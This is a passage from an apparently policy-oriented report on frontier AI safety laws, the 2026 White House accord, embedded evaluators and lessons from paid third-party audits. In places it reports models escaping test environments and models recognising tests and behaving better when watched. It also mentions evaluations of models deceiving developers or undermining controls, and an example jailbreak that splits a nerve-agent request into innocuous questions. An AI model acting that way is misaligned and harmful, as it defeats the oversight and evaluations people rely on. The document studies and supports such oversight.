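The words "comply with" in clause (a), together with the matching words in the penalty section, make a developer's own framework enforceable. Suppose that a framework promises four weeks of outside testing for biological risks before every release, and the developer allows only one. In 2024 that would have been a broken promise and perhaps an embarrassing news story. Now California's attorney general can seek a penalty without proving that four weeks were necessary or that anyone was hurt. Because the developer chose the testing period, the legislature did not need to know how long a good test takes. If the developer also tells the public that it followed its framework, it may violate clause (e) as well.

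Clause (a) also prevents a company from leaving out awkward subjects. Besides thresholds and safeguards, its framework must cover how it secures unreleased model weights, uses outside assessors, responds to incidents and manages the risk that a model it uses internally will get around human oversight. Wang and colleagues found little public evidence about weight security. But clause (a) only requires the company to describe how it "approaches" each topic, so a short, general description might be enough.

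The law also covers only "catastrophic" risks, in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. This part of the law doesn't cover a chatbot that gives bad medical advice to one person at a time.

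New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, takes the same basic approach but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. California usually allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York has also created an office in its Department of Financial Services to register large developers and publish a yearly report. Staff who read the same few companies' frameworks every year may get good at spotting weak ones. But CSIS points out that RAISE lacks the whistleblower protections found in most of the other frameworks it examined. Insiders are the people most likely to know that a company skipped a test.

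The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if their own frameworks allowed the release. The changes that Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated when she signed the bill removed that ban.

### Can a company just rewrite its framework?

One objection to the Californian approach is that a company can rewrite a rule it no longer wants to follow. Anthropic did this in February 2026, less than two months after S.B. 53 took effect. Its original policy had committed it to pause training more powerful models if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Version 3 replaced that commitment with regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the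 pace and the world could end up less safe.

Anthropic's argument may be right, but S.B. 53 would also have allowed a worse one, because clause (b) requires a justification but no official has to approve it. The 30-day period also appears to let a company change its framework, release a model under the new rules and publish the explanation a few weeks later.

A company can also write the exception into its framework in advance. In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision that lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger. A developer with such a provision can lower its safeguards and still comply with its framework. The penalty for broken promises probably makes these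 provisions more attractive, and gives lawyers a reason to replace "will" with "may". It is hard to know how much S.B. 53 has contributed to these changes, because companies were rewriting their frameworks before it passed.

Defenders of the law can reply that companies must now make such changes public and justify them. Anthropic's change made headlines, and anyone could compare the old policy with the new one. This openness is an improvement on Responsible Care. The justification is also a public statement, so a company could be penalized under clause (e) if it makes a materially false claim there about how it manages catastrophic risk.

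Holding companies to their published safety frameworks works best against quiet evasion. A company that skips a promised test now runs a legal risk, and if it rewrites the framework first, the change draws attention. But when a company openly lowers its standards and gives an honest reason, publicity helps only if someone who reads the new version, such as a customer or an insurer, can withhold something the company needs. In Europe a regulator can act directly, because the company's duty to reduce systemic risks stays the same when its framework changes.

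### Why these bills passed

CSIS compared nine documents: six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU code, the Seoul commitments and a model law proposed by Anthropic. Under all nine, developers would adopt a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and take measures to reduce them. Leading companies were already doing most of this, which is why CSIS says the successful bills mirrored industry practice.

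Proposals that went beyond existing practice tended not to become law. None of the newer state bills contains S.B. 1047's shutdown requirement. S.B. 53 was amended in July 2025 to require developers to hire outside evaluators, but the final text omits that requirement. A similar requirement in RAISE met fierce opposition and was also removed. Both laws require developers only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators, though Illinois has since required independent audits.

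The comparison does not show why the modest bills won. Companies lobbied hard, but legislators may also have preferred rules already shown to be workable, and the federal government was threatening states that passed strict AI laws. CSIS describes a "complex coevolution between governments and companies". Lawmakers did not simply copy companies' proposals. Anthropic's proposal had no security measures, whereas all the other documents did.

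A law that mirrors industry practice adds few new requirements for the most careful companies. It matters more for a large developer that never wrote a framework, or wrote one and ignored it. The law also makes it harder for the careful companies to drop the practice later, when competition is fiercer or their leadership has changed.

### The accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new term for AI. He posted the two-page text, including a page of signatures, on his social network, Truth Social (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI,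 Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

The accord sets out four layers of "controls and audits", which the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes at length:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
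- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended".
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The clause about hacking followed several incidents in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached systems outside their test environments. In some ways the accord is more precise than the 2023 commitments, since it is much easier to establish whether a company has a board committee than whether it "empowers" a team. But the third layer has a gap because the accord sets no minimum for what a company's controls should achieve. The auditor checks whether the controls work as the company intended, so a developer with weak controls could pass if they worked as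 designed.

The accord also has no enforcement mechanism. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Mascellino, the text states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. Trump opposes new federal legislation, whereas in 2023 the White House presented the companies' commitments as a step towards it.

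The administration's AI task force began work in October and told companies to report rogue behaviour by their models, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). In addition to an outside auditor, the deadlines agreed in December require each company to form its internal monitoring team and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, each company must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before the standards are due, and Stan reports that they have no deadline for finishing.

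California's law may make the accord partly enforceable. The law requires a large developer's framework to describe the company's use of outside assessors and its internal governance. A company that hires an auditor to satisfy the White House will find it awkward to leave the auditor out of that description. If the framework commits the company to a yearly audit, the state can penalise it for skipping one, unless the company has first changed the framework and published its reasons.

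## What do AI audits and red-team reports check, and who now demands them?

The six companies in the White House accord have until December 31, 2026, to hire outside auditors. A company could meet that deadline with an auditor who spends two weeks reading documents or one whose staff work in the company's offices for months. How much the auditor and everyone else learn depends on what the auditor may ask, see and publish. At the start of 2026, Brundage and colleagues found that developers usually settled these terms in one-off contracts that the public rarely saw.

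### How an audit of a frontier developer works

Suppose again that a developer's framework promises four weeks of outside testing for biological risks before every release. To check this promise, an auditor first agrees the scope with the company, including whether the audit covers models that only the company's own staff use. Brundage and colleagues argue that audits should cover these models, because a model can do harm even if it is never sold. They want audits to cover the whole company and four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the model, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI.

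The auditor also needs a standard to check against. If the standard is the company's own framework, the auditor checks only whether the four weeks of testing took place. Brundage and colleagues would add regulations and industry best practice, which would let the auditor judge whether four weeks is long enough. The White House accord sets only the narrower task of checking a company against its own framework.

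Then the auditor gathers evidence. It might read the testers' contract, check when they had access to the model, and interview the staff who dealt with them. It should find out whether they tested the version that the company later released. It may also need to repeat some of the tests or run new ones, and to read the model's "chain of thought", the working notes it writes before it answers. Some evidence is so sensitive that the company will show it only to one or two auditors, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

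The company usually sees the findings in draft and can correct factual errors. Sometimes the company also revises its own documents. METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report about the risks of AI automating research. In May, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version and published its original review alongside an updated one.

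Before publication, the company marks what it wants to keep secret. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a summary or a redacted copy. They also want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, because a change to the model can make it misleading within days.

### Four levels of assurance

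Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that a reader can tell a light audit from a deep one.

At AAL-1, the auditor examines a particular system for a limited time and takes much of the company's information on trust. The auditor might conclude that a model refused nearly every request for help with a biological weapon, but could say little about how the company handles its other models. At AAL-2, the auditor needs more non-public information and covers risks across the company. The auditor could, for example, compare what the safety team says about its monitoring with the monitoring records. At AAL-3, the auditor takes still less on trust. At AAL-4, the auditor checks continuously and can rule out that the company deceived it about anything important.

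In January 2026 the two highest levels were not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI because that level matched the best existing practice, so companies could adopt it immediately. It also recommends that developers with the most advanced models reach AAL-2 soon. This would hold the companies whose models are likely to pose the newest dangers to a higher standard, without waiting for methods that nobody has developed. The paper's contributors include staff of METR and other organisations that carry out such assessments, and of UL Solutions, which grew out of William Merrill's laboratory. Some of their employers would gain work if companies followed the recommendations.

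### Who gets inside, and on what terms

METR, an outside tester, examined early versions of GPT-4 and Claude in 2023 but later asked people not to call this auditing. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* says that METR worked under confidentiality agreements, had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and did not have enough access for a proper evaluation.

METR got much more access in early 2026, in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to the most capable models the company was using internally, including their raw chains of thought. METR first wrote private reports, then published a joint one after the companies approved what it could disclose.

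In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their companies. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, gives the main argument for this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It points out that outsiders often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. They could not have caught the problem behind the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because it arose much earlier in development. Testing a finished model also cannot show whether the company watches what its models do internally.

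Anthropic acted first, announcing on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR staff had "employee-like access" and would publish their results. The six-person team has company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

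A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. OpenAI can ask the assessors to redact confidential material and to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out the terms for those two assessors. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes further details in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

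| Assessor | Subject | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and how it develops them | Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, for four months | Whether models try to undermine their developer's controls, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI can request redactions, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo needs formal confirmation, or its own proof, to publish what staff tell it |
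| Transluce at OpenAI, for six weeks | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | OpenAI can request redactions; Transluce cannot publish results on models used only internally |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward | OpenAI can request redactions and delays |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers; publishes some findings |

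Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether they may see more than the contract lists. Transluce can complain to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will also get Transluce's unredacted findings. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

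The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious restriction, because risks from internal use are a major reason for putting assessors inside a company. Six weeks is also short. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommends continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

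The companies have reason to be cautious, because an evaluator who works for two rivals could carry secrets from one to the other. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that the companies discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators. Reuters' sources also said that redactions are a problem because the facts a company most wants to hide from competitors are often the ones needed to judge how dangerous its models are.

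### What one METR report lets an outsider know

On November 5, 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff had worked on it for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

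METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The main measurement was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test scores, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

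A reader can therefore learn how METR worked, what it concluded and how unsure it was, but cannot retrace most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had taken place, without which the report would have looked better supported than it was. METR also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

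METR's access also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In August, Anthropic's public risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic's best estimate in the private version was just below two, and it called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate but misleading, and only someone with access to the private report could have known that.

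METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold in Anthropic's own policy, and Anthropic disagreed.

Even people with some official standing have struggled to see the evidence. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report, and the company declined. *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne 2026), a letter dated December 4, then requested a confidential copy by December 11. If a parliamentary committee can't easily get an unredacted report, a bank thinking of buying Ostrey's agent has little chance of seeing one.

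### Why new models come with red-team reports

A red team tries to make a model fail. For example, testers might split a forbidden request about a nerve agent into harmless-looking questions and see whether the model answers them all. Their report describes what the testers tried, what worked and how much effort it took. The developer usually summarises the results in a system card, a document it publishes with a new model.

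No federal statute requires these audits or red-team reports. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, before the White House commitments and the state laws. For GPT-5, outsiders tested skills such as hacking and planning laboratory work, and whether the model would deceive people or undermine their oversight. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists Apollo's findings on deception and sabotage for the system card of GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026.

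OpenAI began these tests voluntarily, but later developments make it awkward to stop. Because California makes large developers disclose the role of any outside evaluators, rivals, journalists and customers will notice a company that used none. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns to reduce risks from AI, has also surveyed developers about who tested their models before release. For its o3 model, OpenAI named the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo and the firm Pattern Labs.

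The hospital wants to know how Ostrey's agent could cause harm. Ostrey can red-team the agent's handling of patient records, but it has to rely on the developer's system card for anything that happened before it rented the model. An insurer can check these reports for the kinds of failure that might lead to claims, and state officials can compare the system card with the developer's framework.

Anyone who demands these reports should check how long the testers had and what they could use. A successful attack proves that the tested version had a weakness, but a failed one proves much less, because criminals will have more time and may think of something else. A finding of "no serious problems" after three days with a locked-down model is weak evidence of safety.

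### Illinois makes the audit compulsory

Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Its legislature passed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to none in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in early July 2026.

The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to undergo audits and have a safety framework start on January 1, 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* adds that a company that later becomes a large frontier developer gets 90 days to comply.

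As in California, the developer writes its own framework, which must cover a set list of topics. The topics in the Illinois General Assembly's text include how the company reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively internally. The auditor must be independent and have access to unredacted material. According to McDermott, its main task is to determine whether the developer "substantially complied" with the framework. The Act also sets rules for publishing the audit results. The state can seek civil penalties, but private citizens cannot sue under the Act.

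Under California's approach, a state official may never learn that a company skipped a promised test. The Illinois audit fills that gap. If a company's framework promised four weeks of biological testing and the company did only one, the auditor would ask for the records and find the shortfall. But a company can still weaken its promise before it cuts the testing. The word "substantially" also leaves room for argument about how many lapses are too many.

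Companies cannot easily confine the audits to Illinois, because they offer the same models nationwide. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the laws of California, New York and Illinois similar enough to amount to a de facto national standard, though only Illinois sets the standard for audits. Companies that already have assessors may need new contracts. An arrangement like Transluce's, in which the company decides on each request for more access, may not satisfy a law that entitles the auditor to unredacted material.

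### Too few auditors and no pass mark

METR appears in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes because few organisations can do this work. Auditors have to understand how companies train models, how tests go wrong and how a large company makes decisions, and most people with that experience work for the developers. Reuters describes one precaution, barring evaluators from working at two companies at once, which would protect trade secrets but make the shortage worse. More money may eventually ease the shortage. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that it and Accenture, a large consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. A separate problem is whether evaluators with such close ties to developers will be strict.

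There is also no agreed score at which a model counts as safe. In September 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, but that will not establish how much deception is too much. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that auditors try to prove or disprove the developer's specific safety claims. This gives auditors something definite to check, but a developer that chooses its own claims can avoid the difficult ones.

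Models can also recognise a test when the scenario looks artificial or resembles tests from their training, and they may then behave better than they would in ordinary use. More tests of the same kind do not solve this, because models may recognise those too. Assessors inside a company can look at other evidence, such as training records and logs of real work. Apollo's assessment at OpenAI will examine whether models have tried to undermine controls during internal use, which looks less like a test.

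## Do audits and certificates improve safety when the audited company pays?

An auditor that depends on its clients for work has a reason to be lenient. Frontier developers choose their own assessors, and Brundage and colleagues found little evidence on whether other arrangements would work better. The best evidence comes from a randomised experiment on factory pollution in India.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

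Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. An audit firm visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the firm. The state certified the auditors, could ban those that cheated, and did not let a firm audit the same plant more than three years in a row.

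The safeguards did not work. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all considered the audits unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, but auditing a textile plant properly cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

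The researchers and the regulator tested a different system on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, 240 plants continued to hire their own auditors. The other 233, chosen at random, had audits under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning.
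- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

Near the end, the engineers also re-checked a sample of plants under the old system. For soot and dust, auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% over it. Auditors had reported nearly three-quarters of the plants at 75% to 100% of the limit, where a result would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

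The new rules reduced these false passes by about 80%. Firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from better firms joining the experiment.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group than in the other (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The estimate is sensitive to a few very high readings and drops to 0.11 if the top 1% are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

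The regulator's enforcement habits probably explain this pattern. Honest audits made plants cleaner mainly where the regulator was likely to act on the violations they reported. It threatened closure or cut off the utilities over 70% of the time when its own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when a plant was less than 50% over.

Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution did jump when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The changes also support one another, since auditors could collect a higher fee without doing more work if nobody re-checked them, and re-checks would have less effect if plants could still hire the most lenient firm.

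### What a certificate tells a buyer

Suppose a bank is choosing among 1,000 vendors of AI agents, 200 of which are unsafe. Auditors wrongly fail 5% of the safe vendors, so 760 of the 800 safe ones get a certificate. If the auditors catch 80% of the unsafe vendors, the other 40 also get certificates, and 5% of the certified vendors are unsafe.

If the auditors catch only 16%, 168 unsafe vendors get certificates and make up 18% of the certified group. The bank would face a 20% risk if it picked from all the vendors at random, so choosing a certified one lowers its risk only slightly. The auditors may still look strict because they have turned away 72 vendors, although 40 of those were safe.

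In general, if *u* is the share of vendors that are unsafe, *c* the share of unsafe vendors that auditors catch, and *f* the share of safe vendors that they wrongly fail, then:

unsafe share of certified vendors = u(1 − c) / [u(1 − c) + (1 − u)(1 − f)]

When *c* equals *f*, the result is *u*, and the certificate is worthless. The figures from Gujarat imply that auditors reported roughly 35% of violations under the old system and 86% under the new one. If AI auditors caught unsafe vendors at those rates, about 15% of certified vendors would be unsafe at the old rate and 4% at the new one. The bank couldn't tell these cases apart from the certificates alone, so it needs to know how the auditors work.

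### Privacy seals on websites

The example assumes that safe and unsafe vendors are equally likely to apply for a certificate, but unsafe vendors may want one more. The privacy company TRUSTe sold seals to websites for up to $7,999 a year. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) tested whether sites with the seal were more trustworthy than sites without it.

Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, whose advisory board he sat on. Its software gave each site a new email address to measure how much junk mail followed, and installed the site's downloads on a test computer to check for spyware. Of 924 popular sites with the TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) proved untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of about 528,000 sites without it. Sites with sign-up forms or downloads can fail in more ways, but sites with the seal still did worse when he compared only sites of that kind.

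TRUSTe (2006) disputed an earlier version of these findings, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every certified site had to make changes first. Its rules did not cover everything SiteAdvisor tested, so a site could send hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Edelman's results therefore show that the seal was a poor guide to whether a website was safe, which is what many visitors took it to mean, but not that certified sites broke the rules.

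There is more direct evidence that TRUSTe enforced its rules weakly. Edelman counted 3,416 user complaints since January 2003, and TRUSTe had not required any site to change anything as a result. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) later alleged that TRUSTe had failed more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013 to conduct the yearly reviews it promised. TRUSTe settled without admitting wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). The FTC (2015) announced a final order requiring TRUSTe to pay $200,000, which is less than $200 for each review it allegedly skipped.

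BBBOnLine, a rival seal program, also charged the websites it certified, but it examined them more closely. Only 3 of its 287 sites (1%) were untrustworthy. This suggests a certifier can be careful even when its clients pay. But the numbers are small, and BBBOnLine's advantage disappeared among sites with forms or downloads.

### The PIP breast implants

European law required breast implants to have a certificate from a "notified body", an organisation that a government has authorised to check products. Manufacturers choose and pay these bodies. The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) used the German certifier TÜV Rheinland, which made 13 checks at PIP between 1997 and 2010 and never found a breach, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP*.

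In March 2010, French health inspectors discovered that PIP had been filling implants since October 2002 with a silicone gel that was not in its approved design. By then, more than 300,000 women had received PIP implants, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France court finds TÜV Rheinland negligent in certifying faulty breast implants*.

PIP's purchasing records could have exposed the fraud. The Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest civil court, noted that PIP bought none of the approved gel in 2004 but made about 20,000 implants that year. TÜV Rheinland's auditors had checked the purchasing department. The court called the mismatch an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit.

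Courts have disagreed about the auditors' responsibility. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to test devices, inspect business records or make unannounced visits, though they had to act on signs of a problem. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) argues that the company's role was to check PIP's procedures and that PIP systematically hid the evidence. German courts ruled in TÜV Rheinland's favor in more than 240 decisions, according to its *PIP breast implants* (2023). Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses* interpreted the French rulings as confirming TÜV Rheinland's liability, but those rulings also overturned all or part of three appeal judgments and sent the dispute to another court.

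None of this proves that TÜV Rheinland was lenient because PIP paid it. A fraudster might also have deceived an auditor paid by the government, at least if the auditor announced its visits and checked paperwork instead of implants. The European Commission later recommended unannounced audits and gave notified bodies guidance on how to carry them out.

### Bias audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, applies to employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants. They must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races, but the law sets no score that the tool must reach.

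In *Null Compliance* (2024), a study led by Lucas Wright of Cornell University, students checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some do not use the tools it covers, and employers decide for themselves whether a tool meets the legal definition, so outsiders cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

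The city's own checks did little to help. The State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 review, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations among 32 companies, where the city had found one. The city had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI, according to a summary reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Even honest auditors can't find bias in tools that nobody asks them to examine. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* notes that the city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

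### Does reputation keep auditors honest?

Defenders of the usual arrangement, in which the audited company pays, argue that an auditor's reputation is its main asset. If an auditor passes clients that should fail, buyers will stop trusting its certificates and good clients will go elsewhere.

In *What Does Reputation Buy?*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested whether more accurate auditors earn more, using data on 17 audit firms in Gujarat. Fifteen of the firms reported, on average, less pollution than engineers found. A firm at the 75th percentile for accuracy seemed to earn about 12% more per audit than one at the 25th, though with so few firms the difference could be due to chance. Plants that hired accurate firms also faced fewer costly penalties, even after the researchers accounted for the plants' earlier pollution.

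The researchers suggest that cleaner plants hired honest auditors to show the regulator that they could be trusted, while dirtier plants hired lenient ones. If so, reputation helps some honest auditors stay in business without improving the rest of the market. AI developers could divide in the same way, with careful companies choosing strict evaluators and careless ones choosing lenient evaluators.

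TRUSTe kept its reputation after the quality of its membership declined, as visitors were slow to notice. Judging by how sites behaved later, Edelman found that none of TRUSTe's 28 members were untrustworthy in January 1998, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members were by January 2006. Meanwhile, the stricter BBBOnLine issued only 631 privacy certificates and then closed the programme to new applicants.

Reputation encourages careful audits best when mistakes come to light quickly and have consequences for the auditor, as they did for Hartford's boiler inspectors. TÜV Rheinland also had a reputation to protect, but the PIP fraud went undetected for more than seven years. A poor audit of a frontier model could go unnoticed even longer if the danger it missed is a rare catastrophe.

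### How AI auditors compare

| Audit | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who re-checks the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | Plant | Plant | Nobody routinely |
| Gujarat, new system | Random draw | Central fund | Independent engineers |
| TRUSTe seal | Website | Website | Nobody routinely |
| PIP implants | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Nobody routinely |
| New York bias audits | Employer or software vendor | Employer or software vendor | City officials, weakly |
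| Frontier AI assessments | Developer | Developer, donors or both | Nobody routinely |

Frontier AI assessments resemble Gujarat's old system much more than its new one. The White House accord leaves each company to hire its own auditor and has no provision for repeating the auditor's tests.

Auditors can depend on a company for access as well as for payment. METR took no payment for its November report on Anthropic, but it needed Anthropic's permission to see the evidence. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may soften their findings to keep access to future models. METR has nevertheless publicly criticised Anthropic's risk reports more than once, and Anthropic has since given it more access. That is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how a developer that doesn't want criticism would treat its evaluators.

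Brundage and colleagues list other possible sources of money for audits, including insurers, business customers, an industry levy and a fund run by a regulator, but don't recommend one. A central fund would come closest to the Gujarat experiment, especially if its managers also chose the auditors. Evaluators need months to learn how a developer works, so assigning a new auditor every year would be wasteful. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complicated audits.

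Re-checking an AI evaluation would be harder than re-checking an audit in Gujarat, where an engineer could return to the same chimney with the same equipment. Brundage and colleagues explain that small differences in how a test is set up can change the result, and that developers sometimes alter a model while evaluators are still testing it. A second evaluator could still repeat a random sample of the tests if the first recorded its methods in full and the developer kept the tested version available.

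## When does voluntary government testing become a licence?

Frontier developers neither choose nor pay a government laboratory, so it avoids the conflict of interest that spoiled Gujarat's old pollution audits. But a government that tests a model may also try to stop its release. In June 2026, American officials forced Anthropic to withdraw its two best models and asked OpenAI to hold back its own, although no statute required either company to get permission before releasing a model.

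A licence has four parts. A company must get approval before it acts, an authority judges the application against a standard, the authority can refuse, and the law penalises a company that goes ahead without approval. American drug approval has all four. A manufacturer must apply to the Food and Drug Administration before it sells a new drug and show that the drug is safe and effective. The agency can refuse, and selling the drug without approval is illegal.

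### Testing by agreement

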